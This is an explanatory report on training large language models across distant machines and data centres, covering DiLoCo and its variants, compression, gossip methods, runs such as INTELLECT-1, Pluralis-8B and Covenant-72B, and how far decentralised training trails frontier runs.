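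Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on an ordinary cluster, and its error was slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B. Both runs used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression raised the error. The reference run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran all of the first and last stages on 24 of its own machines and kept four more in each middle stage, making 44 in all. If all 44 had the same chips, they supplied about 56% of the pooled arithmetic speed. Only the company's machines did the averaging, because a volunteer who left partway through would have spoiled it for the others. The volunteers' median machine had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a typical home PC, and 22% of their machines had the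 L40S, a data-centre card.

Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use, but coordinating them was difficult. It admitted 208 of 612 would-be participants and rejected most requests because the run was full. After volunteers joined, looking something up in the shared directory that machines use to find one another took 9 to 10 times as long, and averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. Adding more copies of a stage also lets the copies drift further apart, so Pluralis didn't add machines to the last stage even though it was slowing down the rest.

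### Could DeepSeek-V3 be next?

Training Pluralis-8B took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the total for DeepSeek-V3. At the same pace, training DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly 12 years. To finish it in three months, Pluralis would need about 5,000 machines like those it used for Pluralis-8B, instead of about 100.

Limited bandwidth might not stop computers on the internet from sharing a large model. If DeepSeek-V3's vectors could also be compressed a hundredfold, the 67 hours of uploading per step in the 28-machine example would fall to 40 minutes, less than the 1.7 hours of arithmetic. Larger models may even compress better. Pluralis compressed the vectors about 50-fold in a 1-billion-parameter model and 100-fold in Pluralis-8B, although Avraham and colleagues don't claim a general rule from two models. They also calculate that the fixed delay at each boundary matters less as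 a model gets wider, because each machine does more arithmetic between messages.

Memory is a bigger problem. In 2024, Long pointed out that one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up only about 2 GB, so even consumer cards can hold it. One of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers takes up about 23 GB at 16 bits, which leaves almost no room on a 24 GB card for gradients or other data. Participants would need much larger cards or would have to split each layer among several machines, which would bring back the communication within layers that pipelines avoid. With 5,000 machines spread over 61 layers, each layer would also have about 80 copies to keep in sync, compared with about 16 in each middle stage of the Pluralis run.

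Thousands of people would also need a reason to take part. Pluralis hopes to charge for access to its models and share the income with contributors, which works only if no contributor can obtain the whole model. Each machine holds one stage of the model, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) propose a defence against copying a model stage by stage. Neighbouring stages regularly scramble their parameters with a random transformation and its inverse. These cancel out, so the model still works, but stages copied at different times don't fit together. Scrambling every 30 seconds made a model run 3% slower. In their tests, repairing a mismatched set took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. They tested the effect on quality with models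 of about half a billion and one billion parameters.

Strangers may still be able to train a large model together over the internet. The largest model shown so far has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eightieth of DeepSeek-V3's size, and one company probably supplied more than half of the computing power. The delay for a single user talking to a model spread over dozens of homes is harder to overcome, because better software can reduce the number of trips data makes between machines but can't shorten each trip.

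## How can distant sites train one model while exchanging little data?

If every site holds a full copy of the model, each can process its own text from the first layer to the last without sending vectors over the internet partway through. The sites only have to keep their copies from drifting apart, which ordinary data parallelism does by averaging their gradients after every batch.

Home connections are far too slow for participants to exchange data at every update of a large model. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3 at 60 megabits a second. Each participant sends about two numbers per parameter for every update, which takes about 8 days at 32 bits per number. At that rate, the training run's 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

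### Averaging every hundred steps

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in which each copy trains alone for many steps between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure. All the sites start with the same parameters. Each site takes H steps on its own data, using AdamW, a standard method that bases each adjustment on running averages of past gradients. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

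Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of copies, θ_old the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ_m site m's parameters at the end.

Subtracting Δ from θ_old would simply give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and takes a second, "outer" step with momentum:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η(Δ + 0.9v)

The vector v accumulates the differences from earlier rounds, and η, the outer learning rate, scales the step. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and four sites move it to 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50. The average difference is 0.03, so plain averaging would give 0.47. If earlier rounds had moved the parameter the same way, leaving v at 0.1, an outer step with η = 0.6 would take it to about 0.42. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging. After the outer step, every site adopts θ_new and starts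 the next round, but keeps its own AdamW averages.

Exchanging every H steps divides total traffic by H. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Charles and colleagues tried values of H from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step gave the worst models, apparently because the outer step works badly when taken that often. Above H = 1, quality fell slowly as H grew, and it fell less for larger models.

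The table applies this to Epoch AI's example, counting only the time spent sending data. In the last two rows, each number is also shortened to 4 bits.

| DeepSeek-V3 over 60 megabits a second | Time per exchange | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| Every 100 steps, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 2,350 | 53 years |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 25 hours | 2,350 | 6.7 years |
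| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 25 hours | 470 | 1.3 years |

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but each exchange still sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. Charles and colleagues simulated this for DeepSeek-V3, assuming 20 seconds per training step. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needs a connection of 687 gigabits a second, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps still needs 72 gigabits a second.

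*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way to spread the traffic out over time. The software divides the parameters into fragments, which the sites exchange in turn. With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, the sites exchange one fragment per step, so they still exchange each parameter only once every 24 steps.

The sites also keep training while a fragment travels. They send their differences at one step and apply the averaged result a few steps later. By then the correction is slightly out of date, but a short delay does little harm. Epoch AI estimates that infrequent exchanges, this overlap and 4-bit numbers together reduce communication about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

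The overlap seems to depend on the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only the overlap, with a delay of five steps and no fragments, and used it to train models with 1.5 billion parameters. The error jumped whenever the copies merged, and training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with Streaming DiLoCo's own settings. A late correction to the whole model is probably much more disruptive than one to a twenty-fourth of it.

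The re-test also showed that continuing to train during an exchange hardly helped on slow links. If an exchange takes as long as 100 training steps, overlapping it with five steps shortens the wait by only 5%.

### Sending fewer bits and fewer numbers

Sites can also round the numbers they send, as developers do when they shrink a finished model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Cutting the differences from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%. Cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. Epoch AI notes that other researchers have trained with 1-bit updates, but not yet at large scale.

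Another option, called sparsification, is to send only some of the numbers, either a random selection or the largest changes. On its own, this would permanently lose small but steady changes. If a parameter should fall by 0.001 in every round, its change may never be large enough to send. Error feedback solves this by storing whatever a site leaves out and adding it to the next round's change. After 50 rounds the stored change has grown to 0.05, which may be large enough to send. Error feedback can also recover what rounding removes.

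Epoch AI estimates that going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large over the same connection. This leaves out the data needed to tell the receiver which parameters the numbers belong to. Marking each parameter as sent or not takes one bit, so the average would be about 2 bits per parameter instead of 1, and the reduction would be fourfold instead of eightfold. When far fewer numbers are sent, the sender can list their positions instead, which takes less data than marking every parameter.

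### What more copies cost

Copies of a model that train separately on different text learn different things, and averaging them gives a worse result as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI, citing Charles and colleagues, says that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5.

Charles and colleagues don't give that figure, but it can be checked against their results. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, tuning the settings separately for each number of copies. With ordinary data parallelism, the error was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. Training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so making up for a 1% higher error takes about 23% more computation.

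| Model size | Error with 2 copies, compared with data parallelism | With 4 copies | With 8 copies | Extra computation to close the gap at 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |

Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power 0.0116. By that formula, the penalty for going from one copy to eight is a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 is therefore a fair average, but the penalty nearly halved between the smallest and largest models.

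Estimates for more than eight copies are much weaker. Epoch AI extrapolates to 10,000 copies and gets a penalty of about six, while the fitted formula gives about nine, but there is no data at that scale to support either. There are also few tests of models larger than 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. Two copies did about 0.2% better than data parallelism at both sizes. Four copies did 0.2% worse at 4 billion and 0.3% worse at 10 billion, so the gap didn't shrink between those sizes. They didn't try eight copies.

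Part of the penalty comes from the averaging. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the differences from separate copies point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging M such differences gives a step about 1/√M as long as any one of them, so with 16 copies the shared model moves only about a quarter as far. They instead average the lengths and directions separately, then multiply the two. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the table that turns tokens into vectors raised the average score on text tests from 52.7% to 54.5%, and on image tests from 28.2% to 33.6%.

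Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of copies. Developers can therefore use more chips at once before extra ones stop speeding up training, which partly offsets the penalty. Even a single copy with an occasional outer step did slightly better than ordinary training at every size the researchers tested, though it saves no traffic.

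### Sites that fail or fall behind

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all the sites still have to reach each exchange together, so if one breaks down or runs slowly, the rest wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes this wait. Each site trains continuously and exchanges averages only through a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready, takes the outer step and sends the new fragment back. Each site overwrites its copy when the new fragment arrives.

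The syncer needs a rule for how long to wait for slower copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest copies were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further differences in speed.

When the syncer waited for all eight copies of the model, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one copy was ready, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding a short grace period for other copies to catch up still kept the chips busy and brought the score back to 37.0%. The syncer also gives more weight to copies that have processed more tokens since the last exchange.

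To test how the system copes with breakdowns, the researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. The experiments actually ran on thousands of chips, and the software dropped part of the batch whenever a simulated chip failed. Eight decoupled copies did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism did so 58% of the time if it could continue on fewer chips, and 27% if it couldn't. The chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the work, shows only the 27% figure for ordinary data parallelism, so it overstates the advantage over the best existing systems.

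In these tests, decoupled training produced models about as good as those trained with data parallelism. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests with eight decoupled copies and simulated failures, and 69.7% with data parallelism under the same failure rate. After the same further training, the decoupled model did worse on a test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) but better on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). These gaps are large and in opposite directions, so they probably reflect noise in the tests more than the method. Decoupled training also matched data parallelism for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters.

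Spare computers can join partway through training. A new computer first has to copy the parameters and AdamW's two running averages from another site, which together are three times the size of the model. The other computers keep training during the transfer, whereas in data parallelism they would have to wait. In one test, the number of copies of the model rose from 4 to as many as 16 for half of the total computation. Training took 62% as long as without the extra chips, compared with 80% for data parallelism.

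### Google DeepMind's bandwidth tests

Douillard reports that in a simulation with eight data centres, data parallelism needs 198 gigabits a second and Decoupled DiLoCo only 0.84. These figures appear to be for a 5-billion-parameter model trained at one step per second, with chips busy about 95% of the time and differences sent as 4-bit numbers. Of the roughly 236-fold reduction, a factor of 24 comes from sending one of 24 fragments per step, and a factor of four from sending 4 bits instead of 16. Overlapping communication with computation probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 2.5.

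The required bandwidth grows with the size of the model and falls as steps get longer. DeepSeek-V3 has 134 times as many parameters as the simulated model, and at 20 seconds a step it would need roughly 6 gigabits a second. That is about 100 times the upload speed of a home connection, but it is ordinary for a link between data centres.

The team also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight copies spread across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard says existing internet links between data centres can provide. Training ran at about the same speed as when all eight copies were in one data centre, because each exchange took no longer than a single computing step.

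The blog post also says that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because they gave data parallelism only the minimum bandwidth available, whereas a company planning a large run would reserve much more. The test therefore supports the claim that distance barely slows Decoupled DiLoCo more strongly than the claim that it would be 20 times faster in practice.

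### Exchanging with only some of the other copies

Gossip methods keep copies of the model alike without a central average. Each copy exchanges parameters with a few others, and information spreads through the group over several rounds. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) combines gossip with sparsification and error feedback, so that each message is small and a copy can contact more partners.

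Gossip makes sparse messages harder to design. In DiLoCo every copy starts a round with the same parameters, so a message that lowers a parameter by 0.02 gives the same value everywhere. In gossip the copies usually differ, so applying the sender's change to the receiver's value wouldn't give the sender's value. SPICE therefore sends the sender's actual values, corrected for changes the sender has held back. Each copy can then exchange messages with new partners every round without any record of their past.

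In SPICE's main experiments, each copy of the model sent about one in 32 of its parameters, those with the largest accumulated changes, to half of the other copies, chosen at random. Raising the number of copies of a 134-million-parameter model from 8 to 128 increased the error by 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for a gossip method that sent the full model to two partners. With 128 copies, SPICE's error was still 1.9% higher than data parallelism's.

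But SPICE saves less traffic as the number of copies grows. With eight copies, each sends an eighth as many values as the model has parameters, 14 times fewer than in data parallelism. With 128 copies, each sends 1/32 of the parameters to each of 64 others, which adds up to twice the model's parameter count. Data parallelism sends the same number of values, and SPICE must also send a 12-bit position with each one. At that scale SPICE no longer saves bandwidth, though it does better on quality than other gossip methods.

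Cagnasso and colleagues had every method in their comparison, including the gossip methods, exchange data after every step. They don't show how SPICE compares with DiLoCo at DiLoCo's usual setting of many steps between exchanges. With eight copies of the model and an exchange every 100 steps, DiLoCo sends about one-seventh as many numbers per step as SPICE does.

SPICE looks strongest on slow links. The team put eight copies of the model on eight graphics cards in one computer and used software to limit their connections to between 1 and 10 gigabits a second. SPICE's speed hardly changed over that range, while data parallelism slowed down a lot. In the same amount of time at 1 gigabit a second, SPICE reached an error 6% lower than data parallelism because it processed more text.

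In another test, the researchers reduced the bandwidth between two groups of copies to 100 megabits a second for five minutes. Data parallelism completed almost no updates, while SPICE kept about two thirds of its speed, or 86% if each copy stopped waiting for late messages after a fixed time. These tests added no delay to the links. The largest model SPICE trained was a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on eight copies.

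### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often improve it through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, software scores them against one another, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers, which any machine with a copy of the model can do alone.

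An answer is far smaller than a gradient. A 10,000-token answer takes up about 40 KB, which a home connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds. The machines that write answers don't have to send one another anything.

Most of the data goes to these machines, because they need the new parameters after each update. A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 64 GB, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep writing during the download, using a version that is typically two to five updates old.

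Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on pooled computers, used this approach for INTELLECT-2. In December 2025, Epoch AI called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run so far. More than 800 machines generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

The need to write so many answers makes the work easier to spread. The speed at which chips read their memory limits how fast they can write answers, so writing takes more chip time than the backward pass even though it takes less arithmetic. Prime Intellect also discarded any set of answers that all scored the same, since the model learns nothing from them, so the machines had to write even more answers for each update. The answer-writing network used four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted the parameters.

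Reinforcement learning of this kind starts from a model already trained on a large body of text, so it still needs the earlier training stage that DiLoCo addresses. Prime Intellect also ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Each site still needs room for the whole model

All these ways of exchanging less data still require each site to hold a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3 needs 10.7 TB of memory during training, not counting activations. That would fill at least 38 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, or about half a rack. Kimi K3 would need about 45 TB, or more than two racks at every site.

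DiLoCo also requires storing the shared parameters from the start of the round and the momentum vector v. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer keeps both in the main memory of ordinary computers, which is cheaper.

People with one gaming card each are much more limited. The RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory can hold the parameters, gradients and running averages of a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A thousand such cards could train that model on more text, but they couldn't train a larger one with DiLoCo, however fast their connections were. Training a larger model would require splitting each copy across several machines, which brings back the traffic between layers that Pluralis tries to compress.

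In reinforcement learning, machines that only generate answers need less memory because they don't store gradients or running averages. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and fits on one RTX 4090.

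## How large a model has been trained outside a single data centre?

Separate organisations have together trained a model with 72 billion parameters, using about a seventh of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. They used decentralised training, in which machines with different owners communicate over the public internet. In multi-site training, one company divides a run among its own data centres, usually linked by private fibre. Multi-site runs can be far larger because the company can buy both the chips and the bandwidth.

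### The largest decentralised runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the 72-billion-parameter model and compares it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B. All three models answered the same MMLU exam questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. The table also includes DiLoCoX, a method that its developers say works for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The computation figures use the rule C = 6PD.

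| Run | Parameters | Computation | Machines | Connections | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | machines of approved participants | internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each | 500 megabits a second down, 110 up | 67.1% |
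| DiLoCoX test (2025) | 107 billion | 4,000 steps only | 160 A800s | slowed to 1 gigabit a second | no finished model |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days in late 2024, on servers that 30 companies and individuals provided on three continents. Each server held a full copy of the model and used DiLoCo, training alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges with the other servers. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the median exchange time as 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The servers spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the last.

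The servers passed their data around a ring, so one slow connection delayed all of them. Connections also slowed down at random, so the software kept measuring their speeds and reordering the ring to make its slowest connection as fast as possible. Servers could join and leave during training, but when four of 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy.

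INTELLECT-1 performed roughly like a good 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023. On MMLU with five worked examples, it scored 37.5%. Meta's 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smaller LLaMA on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. The models were trained on different text, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from training on machines that are far apart.

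Consilience, from Nous Research, was trained with a method that exchanges only part of each update, but at every step. The model's MMLU score is no better than guessing, although its training used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as still under way and tested the model from its first run, so the score may be a poor measure of the method.

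### How Covenant-72B worked

Anyone with eight B200 chips could join the Covenant-72B run without approval. At least 70 participants did, and on average about 17 contributed to each update. Lidin and colleagues used a version of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, in which each participant trains for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes, and then sends the changes to its parameters in heavily compressed form.

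The software cuts each matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers (64 × 64). From each block it sends only the 64 largest changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saves the rest for later rounds, a technique called error feedback. It also sends each number's position in the block, which takes another 12 bits. Sending 14 bits for one number in 64 averages about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every change at 32 bits. This shrinks each participant's message from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

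Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips computed 94.5% of the time. This doesn't fit the stated connection speeds. With 20 participants, each has to download the other 19 messages, about 37 GB in total, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second and would leave the chips computing at most two thirds of the time. Seventy seconds would fit connections roughly eight times as fast, so the paper may say megabits where it should say megabytes. The method still greatly reduces traffic, but the run probably needed faster connections than the paper suggests.

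Because strangers could join the run, their work also had to be checked. Before each update, a program called a validator tested a sample of the contributions on a little text, measuring the model's error with and without each one. It then compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If a contribution helped more with the other text, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled the contributions so that no unusually large one could dominate.

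Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. They exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, an internet company, so the run still depended on some central services.

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model of about the same size, which got 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparison isn't controlled and attribute the differences mainly to training data and recipes. They may be right, but improvements in data since 2023 could also hide a loss in performance from the compression. Testing for that loss would require training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in one data centre.

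Covenant-72B is weak by 2026 standards. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, although under different test conditions. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while K2-Chat, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster, scored 79.0%.

Taking part required expensive hardware. Training a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1.2 TB of memory, which fits within the roughly 1.6 TB on eight B200 GPUs. Pluralis-8B let volunteers join with a single 24 GB card, but it used about half as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

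### The 107-billion-parameter claim

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *DiLoCoX* that their method can train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections. The method, from a China Mobile subsidiary and Zero Gravity Labs, uses pipeline parallelism to split each copy of the model among the chips of one cluster. The clusters keep training while they exchange compressed changes to the model in the background.

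Qi and colleagues' evidence is a short simulation that ran on 160 chips, with software slowing the connections between copies of the model, and stopped after 4,000 steps. The model's prediction error was then 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. That gap of 0.30 means the model gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability on average, though they call the loss of quality negligible. Without compression the error was 4.02, so compression caused part of the increase.

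DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens a second, 357 times as many as ordinary data parallelism. At that speed, processing a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years. Each chip did about 15 trillion FLOP/s, compared with the 340 trillion DeepSeek got from an H800. The test shows the software can handle a model this large, but nobody has used it to train one.

The table leaves out the 32-billion-parameter model in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), because its contributors did only the reinforcement learning.

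### Companies that link their own sites

A company may split a training run because no single site can supply enough power, cooling or space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that modern clusters typically have more than 100,000 accelerators, and that network engineers now distinguish links within a rack, within a data centre and between buildings or regions ("scale-across"). Google's Virgo network, introduced this year, is meant to make a campus of data centres work as one system.

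Google has said that it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres at once. The sites averaged their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI puts the model in the same class as GPT-4, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B.

A "site" can include more than one building. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, connects GPUs in several buildings and should eventually have about a million GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Meta has already used the first stage to train some of its Muse models. The buildings are in one area, so Prometheus is closer to a very large data centre than to a group of distant ones.

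Amazon's Project Rainier is more spread out. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the project, that its chips are in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic uses most of them to run its models and some for training in the evenings, when fewer people are using Claude. Anthropic could be running separate training jobs in each state, so this doesn't show that a single run covers all three.

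### What fast fibre changes

In July 2026, DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, announced that it had joined two clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips 52 miles (84 km) apart for the cloud company WhiteFiber. The connection carries 111.2 terabits a second, about a million times the upload speed of a Covenant participant. In the announcement, DriveNets calls this the first commercial system of its kind but does not name any model trained on it.

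Two sites of 1,024 H800 chips each, joined by a 10-terabit-per-second cable, would spend about 1.1 seconds of a 1.3-second training step exchanging DeepSeek-V3's gradients. A link about ten times as fast would cut the exchange to about 0.1 seconds, so the sites could average their gradients at every step and avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality.

Even with this link, splitting individual layers between the two sites would work poorly. If each group of experts were spread evenly over both sites, half of the 51 GB that every chip receives per step would have to cross between them. In total, 26 TB would cross in each direction, which would take 1.9 seconds. The company would do better to keep each copy of the model at one site.

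More bandwidth cannot remove the delay, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in glass fibre, and real cables rarely run in a straight line. The table assumes the same 1.3-second step and a link of 111.2 terabits a second at every distance. The third column is for sites that share every layer by tensor parallelism, which takes at least 244 exchanges per step.

| Distance | Round trip | Minimum delay per step if the sites share every layer | Data on its way or awaiting confirmation |
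|---|---|---|---|
| 84 km | 0.8 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 12 GB |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 1.2 seconds | 140 GB |
| 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 12 seconds | 1.4 TB |

Averaging gradients needs only about one round trip per step. At 1,000 km this adds less than 1% to the step's duration. At 10,000 km it adds about 8%, though the chips can keep computing during some of that delay. Sharing layers between sites becomes unworkable well short of 10,000 km.

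Distance also makes traffic harder to control. DriveNets says that AI training sends a few enormous flows of data in synchronised bursts, and that links between sites usually carry less than the network inside either one. If too much data arrives at once, word reaches the sender only after a delay, when gigabytes more may already be on the way. The equipment has to store the surplus, or drop it and have it sent again, while chips at both sites wait.

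### Ten sites of one gigawatt

Epoch AI describes how companies such as Microsoft and Google could link several sites for a training run that needs 10 gigawatts. One location may never get that much power, but ten might get one gigawatt each. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so ten together could complete one of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 60 times its estimate for Grok 4.

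The rules from earlier sections give a rough estimate of the bandwidth such a run would need. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train a dense model with about 16 trillion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests a batch of about 116 million tokens, so each step of a 100-day run would take about three seconds. To average 16-bit gradients at every step, each site would have to send and receive about 145 terabits a second.

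That is only slightly more than DriveNets says its link can carry, and 8-bit gradients would halve the traffic. A network of ten sites would need many such links, some much longer than 84 km. If that proved too expensive, the company could exchange updates less often, as Google DeepMind did in its four-region test.

### How far behind are the decentralised runs?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. The largest run in the comparison used about 800 times less, and INTELLECT-1 used about 8,000 times less.

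Decentralised projects were growing faster, though. Epoch AI calculated that the computation used to train their models had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs did not keep up that pace. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished 15 months before the Covenant paper came out in March 2026. This is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind so far, but it used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, released eight months earlier. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used even less. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one large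 project could restore the old one, but these results give no sign that decentralised training is catching up.

The gap between Covenant-72B and today's largest models is probably wider, but companies don't publish how much computation they used to train their 2026 models. If that amount has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest training runs would now use about 7,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

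Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The Covenant paper reports twenty participants, each processing about 12 million tokens every 21 minutes, which implies only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times less than the Atlanta site. Epoch AI's figure is probably closer to the theoretical peak of the participants' chips.

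### How large could a decentralised network become?

Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth will be the main obstacle. It thinks stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, which would need 64 times as much training computation. Exchanging data while the machines compute could allow another fourfold increase in training computation. Together these would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's total, although nobody has tested all the techniques together at that scale.

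Finding the chips would be harder. In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may sit idle for long periods, but a network could use them only if their owners lent them. Epoch AI therefore looked at how much computing power earlier networks had attracted.

Folding@home, whose volunteers run protein simulations on their computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, again about as much as GPT-4 needed. This overestimates how much training such a network could do, because clusters run well below their peak speed and protein simulations, unlike training, need little communication between computers.

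Decentralised training runs might grow larger if participants earned money, as they do in Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines could not be used for this training because they can do little except Bitcoin's own calculation, but the network's value indicates how much money a decentralised network can attract.

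Jaghouar and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same example. They point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and argue that a community with the right incentives might exceed any centralised training facility. The disagreement is over whether to compare power or money. By these figures, Bitcoin's equipment costs only about $3 per watt and an AI data centre about $30, so the same investment buys a tenth as much power in AI chips. Money seems the better guide, since contributors to an AI network would have to buy AI chips or give up using their own for other work.

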